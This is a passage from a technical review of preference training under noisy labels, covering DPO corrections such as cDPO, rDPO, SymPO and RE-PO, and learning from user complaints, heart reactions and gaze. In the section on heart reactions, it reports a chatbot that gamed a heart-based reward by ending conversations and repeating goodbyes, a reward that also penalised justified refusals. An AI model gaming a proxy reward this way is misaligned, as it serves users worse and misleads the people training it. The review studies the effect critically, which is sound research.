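This direction has a component of $\cos 54^\circ-\cos 72^\circ=0.28$ along the correct vector, which is positive even though a student with 80% accuracy is more accurate than both teachers.

If both teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction. The vector $v$ then lies only 27° from the correct one, and a classifier that used $v$ alone would be 85% accurate. Similarly, if two weak models both give the wrong year for the Berlin Wall but one explains the causes better, the pair of answers carries little information about the year and favors the better explanation.

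If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they do not cancel, and $v$ alone is only 57% accurate. Small steps along $v$ can still raise the student's accuracy, but only from 80% to 80.2% at most, and training for too long lowers it towards 57%.

A theorem in the paper gives a condition for improvement with a suitable step size and training length. Let $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. The student improves with high probability if the dimension is large enough and

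$$\kappa=(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2)-a_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$, respectively, that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first term grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second term is large when the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing mistakes. It is usually small in high dimensions, because two random directions are almost perpendicular. With the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

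Real models' errors are not random, so the second term may not be small. If a student already writes too much and the stronger teacher writes longer answers than the weaker one, training may make the student's answers even longer. DPO can push a trait far past its level in the preferred text, as the 81 headings show.

Preference training can also work poorly when the two responses differ too little in quality, or when both are too good. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, gains grew with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, as rated by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Training the Tülu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. In those runs, training lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this discouraged good behaviour,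 since even the rejected responses were much better than the Tülu model's own.

### Complaints and praise in conversation logs

The theory supports learning from small edits by ordinary users, but neither CoRLL nor the delta experiments used human edits. Many chatbot users write another message, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot, instead of editing the text. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied these messages in two large collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

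Finding this feedback automatically introduces more errors. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) instead prompts the model being trained to classify users' replies to its past actions. The prompt tells the model to count moving on to the next stage as positive feedback, although a user may also move on after giving up.

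Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to earlier prompts, sometimes with the user's complaint included, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate those answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table gives scores after training on WildChat conversations.

| New answers used for training | MT-Bench (Vicuna, Mistral) | WildBench (Vicuna, Mistral) |
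|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09, 3.09 | 26.0, −19.0 |
| To random prompts | 6.19, 5.96 | 28.7, 56.2 |
| To prompts that drew complaints | 6.38, 5.77 | 28.0, 51.7 |
| To the same prompts, with the complaint included | 6.86, 6.32 | 23.4, 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the complex ones. With LMSYS conversations, it helped only Vicuna on the short questions and again hurt both models on the complex ones. Much of the overall improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since even new answers to random prompts raised every score.

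A user's complaint often adds a requirement that the original prompt did not contain. A reward model given only the original LMSYS prompt scored the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it in 19% of cases. With the complaint included, the figure was 48%. Training on such answers teaches the language model to guess at unstated requirements, which may be why it did worse on detailed requests that already stated what the user wanted.

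Praise can also mislead more dangerously. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers found examples of users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Choosing what to learn from a complaint

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to separate corrections from extra requests. Their method, SLIFT, uses the model itself to split each follow-up message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original task. A factual correction applies to any good answer, so SLIFT trains it into the model's default behaviour. An analogy from the kitchen is optional, so a separate component learns when such a refinement is appropriate. SLIFT ignores unrelated requests, such as one for a poem.

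On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, SLIFT raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while plain DPO on pairs built from the same logs lowered it to 47.8. SLIFT also raised a second model's score, and DPO again lowered it. When the researchers removed the training examples that taught the second model when to leave an answer alone, its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

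Gains were smaller on real conversations, where the second model's win rate against the original logged answers rose by only about one percentage point. Real feedback was also less useful. An AI annotator found feedback that was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones. Matching the two sets by type of task raised the real figure only to 54.0%. Results with simulated users, including those for CoRLL, may therefore overstate how much a model would learn from real users.

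### Reactions, mouse movements and gaze

Emoji reactions are easier to collect than complaints but contain less information. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages do. They treated every other message as a negative example, although most users who leave no heart have probably not judged the message.

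The researchers added this reward to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested each version with real users on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model learned to end conversations, sometimes by repeating its goodbye in every turn. Hearts reflect warmth more than accuracy, and the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It also penalised some justified refusals, since users rarely reward a refusal. But it was good at predicting hearts, which was its purpose. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average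 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the heart rate.

Mouse movements and gaze require no deliberate response from the user. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of online workers reading chatbot answers and tracked their gaze by webcam. On 695 comparisons, reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. Adding features of reading behaviour raised this to 64%. DPO on the resulting predictions improved eight language models by an average of 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone.

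These signals measure attention, not approval, and a reader may linger on a passage because it is confusing. Mouse data were the more useful of the two, but partly because people have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it, so the signal could be biased by length. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model.

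If the errors were random, a label that is right 64% of the time would contain about 8% as much information as a clean one, compared with 1% for a label that is right 55% of the time. A busy service could make up for such weak labels by collecting more of them, but that would not correct a bias towards answers long enough to need scrolling.

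## Correcting the loss for an assumed flip rate

A team that can't collect more preference pairs to outweigh wrong labels can change the loss instead. The simplest changes keep the labels as they are and apply the same correction to every pair, usually based on an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$.

Write $L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the pairwise logistic loss at margin $m$. If the label is wrong, the loss should have been $L(-m)$. The two losses differ only by the margin itself:

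$$L(-m)=\log(1+e^{m})=L(m)+m$$

### Label smoothing, or conservative DPO

Label smoothing treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)L(m)+\varepsilon L(-m)=L(m)+\varepsilon m$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit Eric Mitchell with the version for DPO, called conservative DPO (cDPO). The added term penalises large margins. The slope of the loss is $\varepsilon-\sigma(-m)$, which is zero at $m=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Training therefore stops raising a pair's margin at 1.39 if $\varepsilon$ is 20%, and at 2.20 if it is 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1.39 still lets the policy multiply the odds of the preferred response by about a million, whereas plain DPO sets no limit.

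The limit keeps a model from memorising a wrong label too strongly, but it does not correct for flips. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered an item's win probability from 80% to 68%. Plain DPO, given enough labels, learns 68%. Label smoothing lowers this further, to 60.8%, as if another 20% of the labels had flipped.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, minimises

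$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(m)-\varepsilon L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(m)-\frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. To see why, let $m$ be the margin under the clean label. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the stored label is the same, and the pair contributes $L(m)-\frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon}$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label has flipped, and the pair contributes $L(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon}$. The average is

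$$(1-\varepsilon)L(m)+\varepsilon L(-m)-(1-2\varepsilon)\frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(m)+\varepsilon m-\varepsilon m=L(m)$$

With enough labels, rDPO therefore recovers the 80%. It also removes the distortion that made flipped labels incompatible with a Bradley–Terry model.

The two corrections behave differently, as their slopes show. A negative slope means that training raises the margin. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

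| Margin | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.88 | −0.68 | −1.21 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −0.02 | +0.18 | −0.35 |

At a margin of 2, cDPO reduces the margin, while rDPO increases it further to compensate for flipped pairs. Suppose the margin under the clean label is 2 and 20% of labels are flipped. The rDPO loss has a slope of −0.45 on the correctly labeled pairs. The flipped pairs show a margin of −2 and contribute a slope of 1.21 in the wrong direction. The average is $0.8\times(-0.45)+0.2\times1.21=-0.12$, which is the slope for clean labels.

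One drawback of the correction is higher variance. At the same margin, flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times that of the plain loss, which is 1.7 times at a flip rate of 20% and 5 times at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum, but this also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor.

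The loss also has no lower limit. At $\varepsilon=20\%$ it is −0.54 at a margin of 2 and −3.33 at a margin of 10, and its slope is always steeper than −0.33. A model that can memorise its training data can keep lowering the loss by raising the margin of every pair, including mislabelled ones. The proof relies on flips averaging out across similar pairs, so rDPO is probably safer with one or two passes through the data than with many.

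Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO with clean data. This is the same factor as in the single-pair calculation, so the correction removes the distortion but does not restore lost information. The result assumes that the policy is linear in fixed features and that the reference model's responses cover those features well. For neural networks, their bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

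In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The task was easy, since rDPO matched the clean-label score using labels that contain about as much information as 400 clean ones.

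The second experiment used Anthropic's HH dialogues with no added flips. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues had tried four values of $\varepsilon$ for rDPO on a smaller model and used the best, 10%, for both rDPO and cDPO, so cDPO might have done better with its own search.

### Putting the flips into the predicted probability

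An older correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the predicted chance of the stored label is $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(m)$, and training minimises

$$-\log\left(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(m)\right)$$

Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in this way, with a flip rate of 5%. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that the average of this loss is not the clean loss. But Xu and colleagues prove that minimising it on flipped labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones, provided the flip rates are correct.

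This loss is also bounded. At $\varepsilon=20\%$ it lies between 0.22 and 1.61, and its slope at a margin of −4 is only −0.05, compared with −0.98 for plain DPO, so a pair that the model confidently orders against its label hardly affects training. An unbiased result therefore doesn't require an unbiased loss, and this alternative avoids the unlimited rewards of rDPO.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

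Suppose the true flip rate is $\varepsilon$ but the engineer uses $\hat\varepsilon$. With enough labels on a pair, rDPO multiplies the better item's clean lead over 50% by

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

while cDPO multiplies it by $(1-2\varepsilon)(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. The table shows the win probability that each method learns for an item that wins 80% of clean comparisons, when the true flip rate is 20%.

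| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 10% | 64% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 61% | 80% |
| 30% | 57% | 95% |
| 40% | 54% | No finite margin |

When the assumed flip rate is too low, rDPO removes only part of the distortion, so on average it does no worse than no correction. It exaggerates preferences when the rate is too high. Once the assumed rate reaches the share of labels that favour the losing item, raising the margin always lowers the average loss, so no finite margin is best. This happens first on pairs where one item is clearly better. For example, an item that should win 95% of comparisons gets 77% of the labels when 20% are flipped, so the problem arises at an assumed rate of 23% or more. With cDPO, too high a rate only makes the model's preferences too weak.

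An engineer who thinks the flip rate lies between 15 and 25% should therefore give rDPO the lower figure. Estimates from annotator agreement are often too high, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for disagreement about close pairs and $\varepsilon$ should cover only the remaining errors. Labels on pairs with an obvious winner give the best measure of these errors. If 8% of those labels are wrong, the random flip rate cannot be much above 8%.

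She can also try several values and compare the resulting models on held-out pairs, even if those labels contain random flips too. When a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 75% will score 65%, and one with 70% will score 62%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap is smaller, so she needs more test pairs to detect it. The value that trains the best model does not measure the actual flip rate. The 10% that worked best on the HH dialogues is well below the 25 to 30% of wrong labels that Im and Li cite for that dataset.

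### Symmetric losses

The symmetric losses in Haddad's analysis of search rankers also work for preference pairs, and they tolerate random flips without an assumed rate. If $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ equals a constant $K$ for every margin, the average loss over random flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)+\varepsilon\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\ell(m)+\varepsilon K$$

Flips therefore do not move the minimum of the loss.

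The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-m)$, is symmetric and falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises. The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1, and is flat elsewhere. The unhinged loss, $1-m$, is a straight line with no lower limit. As rDPO's assumed flip rate nears one half, its loss approaches the unhinged loss, apart from a scale factor and a constant.

These losses can be hard to optimise. The slope of the sigmoid loss has size 0.25 at a margin of zero but only 0.02 at −4, so a label has little effect on training when the model strongly favours the response that the label rejects. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the model is wrong, the label does little to correct it. DPO has an advantage here because every margin starts at zero, where the slope is steepest.

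Symmetric losses also discard the strength of each preference. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as an item's margin grows, whether the item wins 51% or 99% of comparisons. With DPO, the length of training therefore determines how far the policy moves from the reference model, and $\beta$ no longer sets a stopping point.

### SymPO and its guarantee

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one and call the result SymPO. They also aim to handle asymmetric noise, in which the chance of an error depends on whether the first or the second item is better.

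Suppose a labeller favours the left answer, erring on 5% of pairs when the left answer is better and 35% when the right one is. The loss depends only on the margin between the marked winner and the marked loser, so swapping the two answers and reversing the label leaves it unchanged. We can therefore treat the positions as if they had been shuffled at random. If the left answer is better in a share $\pi$ of the original pairs, the flip rate after shuffling is $0.05\pi+0.35(1-\pi)$, which is 20% when $\pi$ is one half. SymPO doesn't require any of these numbers as inputs.

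The argument holds if the answers were already in random order when the annotator judged them. It fails for Nishimori and colleagues' motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's answer is always listed first and is truly better in 45% of comparisons, and the annotator mislabels 40% of the comparisons GPT-4 should lose and none that it should win. GPT-4 then gets $0.45+0.55\times0.4=67\%$ of the labels. Shuffling the answers afterwards gives an average flip rate of 22%, but random flips at that rate would have given GPT-4 only 47% of the labels. The errors depend on which model wrote the answer, not on its position, so a symmetric loss wrongly ranks GPT-4 above the older model.

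For noise that is truly random, SymPO has a guarantee based on rank preservation. A learned reward is rank-preserving if, whenever one response is truly better than another, it also gets the higher learned reward. Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising a symmetric loss on the noisy labels produces such a reward, and that the resulting policy has a higher average true reward than the reference model. The second step follows from an identity:

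$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(r,\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward. If training raises the probability of better responses by a larger factor, $r$ and the ratio rise together, so their covariance is positive.

The size of the guaranteed improvement is unknown. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data in which any two responses might be compared, whereas a typical preference dataset compares each response with only one or a few others. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover limited data, or labeling errors that are more common when the two responses are similar.

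### Results with symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues first trained a network to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, its accuracy was 58.3% with the logistic loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 70.8% with the ramp loss. The unhinged loss tolerates noise in theory, but with no added flips it reached only 77.7%, while the other losses were near 90%. Training ran for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, which was probably long enough for the network to memorise wrong labels under the logistic loss.

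They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs from either the HH dialogues or UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama model's answers with reference responses. The table gives win rates averaged over ten random seeds. *ROPO* (2024) combines several techniques, but the researchers tested only its loss, which adds a small amount of logistic loss to the sigmoid loss.

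| Loss | HH, 0% flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat plain DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points at 40% flips, but it was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips. So over half of its advantage came from something other than resistance to the added noise, perhaps resistance to errors in the original labels. In the journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues claim "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods at high noise.

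The rDPO figures may be unreliable, because the 2025 appendix prints the rDPO formula with a plus sign where the original has a minus. That change would turn rDPO into a rescaled cDPO, so if the code had the same mistake, the experiment did not test rDPO. The appendix also swaps the weights in the cDPO formula, but the code cannot have had this error, because cDPO would then have learned to prefer the rejected responses.

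### Distributionally robust DPO

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for data that differ from the training set. It usually minimises the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the observed one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to DPO under the name Dr. DPO. The danger it guards against is that flips have distorted the stored pairs, so that the clean distribution lies somewhere nearby. The loss is

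$$-\beta'\log\mathbb E\left[e^{-L(m)/\beta'}\right]=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb E_Q[L(m)]+\beta'\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

where $P$ is the distribution of stored pairs, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The right-hand side shows that Dr. DPO uses the most favourable reweighting rather than the worst one. It gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-L(m)/\beta'}$, so pairs that the model already orders in agreement with their labels count more. A worst-case reweighting would put more weight on the pairs with the highest loss, many of which have wrong labels.

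The parameter $\beta'$ controls how much the loss reduces the influence of high-loss pairs. In plain DPO, a pair with a margin of −2 has 7.4 times the influence of a pair with a margin of 2. The ratio falls to 5 at $\beta'=5$ and to 1 at $\beta'=1$. At $\beta'=0.5$, the pair with the negative margin has about a seventh of the other's influence. A very large $\beta'$ gives plain DPO again, while a very small one makes the model train on little except the easiest pairs.

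At $\beta'=1$, Dr. DPO is closely related to SymPO. Since $e^{-L(m)}=\sigma(m)$, its loss becomes $-\log\mathbb E[\sigma(m)]$, which is lowest exactly when the average sigmoid loss is lowest. It therefore tolerates random flips, as SymPO does, and has the same weakness when the model is confidently wrong.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes DPO-PRO, which guards against errors in the preference probabilities and takes the prompts and responses as given. In a simple version of this approach, the stored label's true probability may be as low as $1-\delta$ instead of 1. The worst-case loss at a positive margin $m$ is then $L(m)+\delta m$, which is the label-smoothed cDPO loss with $\varepsilon=\delta$.

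### Comparisons by other researchers

Papers that use these methods as baselines offer a fairer test, because their authors had no stake in how the older methods ranked. We still have no independent overall winner, since the new method a paper proposed led in nearly every comparison. The table omits those new methods and lists win rates, which are comparable only within a row.

| Study, model and data | Added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
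|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CompassDPO*, Pythia-2.8B, safety | None | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 57.4 |
| Same | 30%, random | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 52.9 |
| *CompassDPO*, Llama-3-8B, safety | None | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| *CompassDPO*, Qwen2.5-7B, safety | None | 75.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 88.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20%, by features | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.9 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40%, by features | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | – |

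Dr. DPO did best in every row that includes it, but this may not be because it resists flips. On Pythia-2.8B, it led DPO by 13 points with no added flips and by 11 with 30%. Dr. DPO dropped 4.5 points when the flips were added, while DPO dropped 2.4. On the two larger models with no added flips, rDPO did 7 to 13 points better than DPO, and cDPO did 8 to 10 points worse. This may be because safety training benefits from larger margins, which rDPO encourages and cDPO restrains.

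Xu and colleagues made flips depend on features of the pair, such as response length. On Pythia-1B with 20% flips, cDPO had a much higher win rate than rDPO, but rDPO ordered more of the clean test pairs correctly, 61.7% against 59.0%. Win rates were also erratic. Plain DPO's fell to 56.4% at 20% flips and rose back to 64.4% at 40%. These results do not show whether cDPO or rDPO is better.

### Why one correction cannot repair a bias

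With enough labels, every method above gives the higher score to the item in a pair that was chosen more often. Some methods shrink the gap between the two scores and others widen it, but none can reverse the order, even when the worse item was chosen more often because of bias.

Suppose labellers favour long answers. The short answer is better in a quarter of the pairs, and labellers choose the long one 80% of the time in those pairs. They make no mistakes in the rest, so the flip rate of the whole dataset is 20%. In the affected pairs, plain DPO learns a win probability of 20% for the better answer, which matches its share of the labels. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, cDPO learns 32%, which still favours the long answer, but less strongly. rDPO makes the bias worse, even though 20% is the correct average flip rate. It multiplies the long answer's lead by $1/0.6$, which lowers the better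 answer's win probability to zero.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their simulation flipped the label of every pair whose features gave it a high enough score, so it reversed whole groups of similar pairs. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped this way, Pythia-1B ordered 53.9% of clean test pairs correctly after cDPO, 51.9% after plain DPO and 47.7% after rDPO, which is worse than guessing.

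Correcting a bias requires either a correction that differs from pair to pair or information from outside the labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the scores of separate reward models. It reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. But a reward model trained on the same labels can inherit their bias, so an engineer should first check its scores on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

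## Finding, down-weighting or reversing suspect labels

Unlike corrections that treat every pair alike, the methods in this section try to identify which pairs have suspect labels, then drop those labels, give them less weight or reverse them. Most rely on the output of a model that has usually been trained on the same suspect labels.

### Dropping close pairs

The simplest filter removes pairs whose two responses seem almost equally good. In their controlled study of added noise, Gao and colleagues scored both responses with the gold reward model, converted the difference into a confidence, $\sigma(|r_1-r_2|)$, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps everything, and each increase of 0.1 removed almost 20% of the data.

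The filter did not help against random flips. These are as common on clear pairs as on close ones, so removing the close pairs shrank the dataset without lowering the flip rate. Against Bradley–Terry and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved results on both tasks at every noise rate, although it discarded more than half of the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse for every kind of noise.

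Discarding half of a dataset can help when the wrong labels are concentrated in that half. In the summarisation runs with 25% Bradley–Terry noise, a pair with a confidence of 0.6 had a 42% chance of a wrong label, compared with 15% for a pair with a confidence of 0.9. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of these close and clear pairs, and a model should learn the same thing from both. Noise reduces the better item's lead to 0.16 of its clean value on the close pairs and 0.70 on the clear ones, for an average of 0.43. Dropping the close pairs raises the lead to 0.70 but makes random error about 1.4 times as large, so the signal still gains at least 15% relative to the error. If flips were equally likely on every pair, dropping the close pairs would leave the lead unchanged, and the signal would lose 29% relative to the error.

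The filter used only the size of the gap, not whether the label agreed with the gold model. An engineer with a gold model could relabel every pair. In practice, engineers have only a reward model trained on noisy labels, which may be wrong about which pairs are close, so the experiment shows roughly the best this kind of filter can do.

### What a single label can reveal

A filter that compares the label with the model's opinion could in principle catch random flips too. Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how well this can work. Suppose the true difference in scores between two items is $d$, and that flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand. Even someone who knows $d$ exactly will misjudge whether a single label was flipped with probability

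$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 38% at a difference of 0.5, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. Identifying every flip among 20,000 labels would require differences of about 10 on all the pairs, and real preferences are rarely so one-sided.

Flipped labels are usually less common than unflipped ones, which makes it harder to show that a particular label was flipped. If 10% of labels are flipped and a label contradicts a true score difference of 2, there is a 55% chance that it was not flipped, because labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the worse item 12% of the time at that difference. A method that reversed every such label would corrupt more labels than it corrected.

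### RE-PO, which estimates the reliability of each label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, turn this kind of reasoning into a training method. They assume that each annotator $k$ passes on the true preference with probability $\eta_k$, her reliability, and reports the opposite otherwise. Nobody observes which labels are correct, so RE-PO alternates between estimating this and training the policy, a standard approach called expectation-maximization:

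1. For each label, take the policy's current probability $p$ that the marked winner is preferred, and compute the probability that the label is correct:
$$w=\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$
2. Update the policy with the loss $w\,L(m)+(1-w)\,L(-m)$, where $L$ is the pairwise logistic loss.
3. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of her recent labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

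Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.8 and the policy gives the response she marked as the winner a 30% chance of being better. Her label is correct with probability $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, or about 63%. That would rise to 89% if her reliability were 0.95 and fall to 39% if it were 0.6, so a label that disagrees with the policy gets less weight when the annotator is less reliable. If her labels in this batch have an average $w$ of 0.7 and the update rate is 0.1, her reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

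The slope of the weighted loss is $p-w$, here $0.30-0.63=-0.33$, compared with −0.70 for plain DPO. The label still pulls the policy towards its marked winner, but about half as strongly. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, $w$ is always larger than $p$ when the reliability is above one half, so the update cannot reverse, although they write that a very low $w$ reverses it. For example, at $p=0.05$ and a reliability of 0.8, $w$ is only 0.17, but the slope is still −0.12.

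If the dataset does not identify its annotators, RE-PO uses a single reliability $\eta$ for everyone. The slope of its loss then equals that of $-\log(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(m))$ from the previous section, with $\varepsilon=1-\eta$. The difference is that RE-PO estimates the flip rate $\varepsilon$ during training.

### When the reliability estimates can be trusted

According to a theorem in the RE-PO paper, repeated updates converge to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, given unlimited data and a policy whose probabilities already match the true preferences. A policy that has fully fitted the flipped labels violates the second assumption. For example, if flips lower an 80% preference to 68% in the labels and the policy learns to predict 68%, its prediction matches the labels exactly, and the estimated reliability rises to 1.

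In a test with a small Qwen model and artificially flipped labels, RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true reliability. Some of its judgements of individual labels are also convincing. One prompt asked for a text to be classified with a single number from 1 to 14. The response labelled as better gave the right number but then invented a long series of further problems, some with wrong answers, while the rejected response stopped after a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7% chance of being correct.

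The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers. The first two rows use preference data without annotator names. The last two use MultiPref, which has 227 annotators.

| Model and data | DPO | DPO with label smoothing | rDPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback prompts | 28.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback prompts | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 44.1 |
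| Mistral-7B, MultiPref | 28.8 | – | – | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.7 | – | – | 41.1 |

RE-PO's gains were no larger on average when it could distinguish between annotators, so they may come more from the shape of the loss than from identifying careless annotators. A run on MultiPref with a single reliability value shared by all annotators would settle this.

The 7-point gain on Mistral also depends on the initial reliability. The win rate was 35.5 with an initial value of 0.9, but 30.9 with 0.99 and 31.1 with 0.75, which are only 2 to 3 points above plain DPO. According to the theorem, the initial value should not matter. Cao and colleagues used the best setting from this comparison in their main results, so a new user should probably expect smaller gains.

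### Predicting flips from features of the pair

An annotator may be reliable on short answers and careless on long ones. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, therefore uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The inputs are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards.

FA-DPO alternates between training the regression and training the policy, using the loss $-\log\left((1-\varepsilon_i)p+\varepsilon_i(1-p)\right)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the flip probability of pair $i$. Unlike RE-PO with a reliable annotator, it can reverse a label. At $p=0.5$, a pair with a flip probability of 20% gives the loss a slope of −0.3 in the logit of $p$, which moves the policy towards the marked winner. At a flip probability of 80%, the slope is +0.3 and the policy moves away from the marked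 winner. If labels on long answers keep contradicting what the policy has learned from short ones, the regression can raise the flip probability for long answers as a group.

FA-DPO worked very well in simulations that reversed the labels of groups of similar pairs. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B ordered 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 65.0% after plain DPO. FA-DPO's accuracy was about the same when 20% were reversed. Its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for plain DPO. On the original labels, Pythia-1B ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO, but the two win rates were almost equal.

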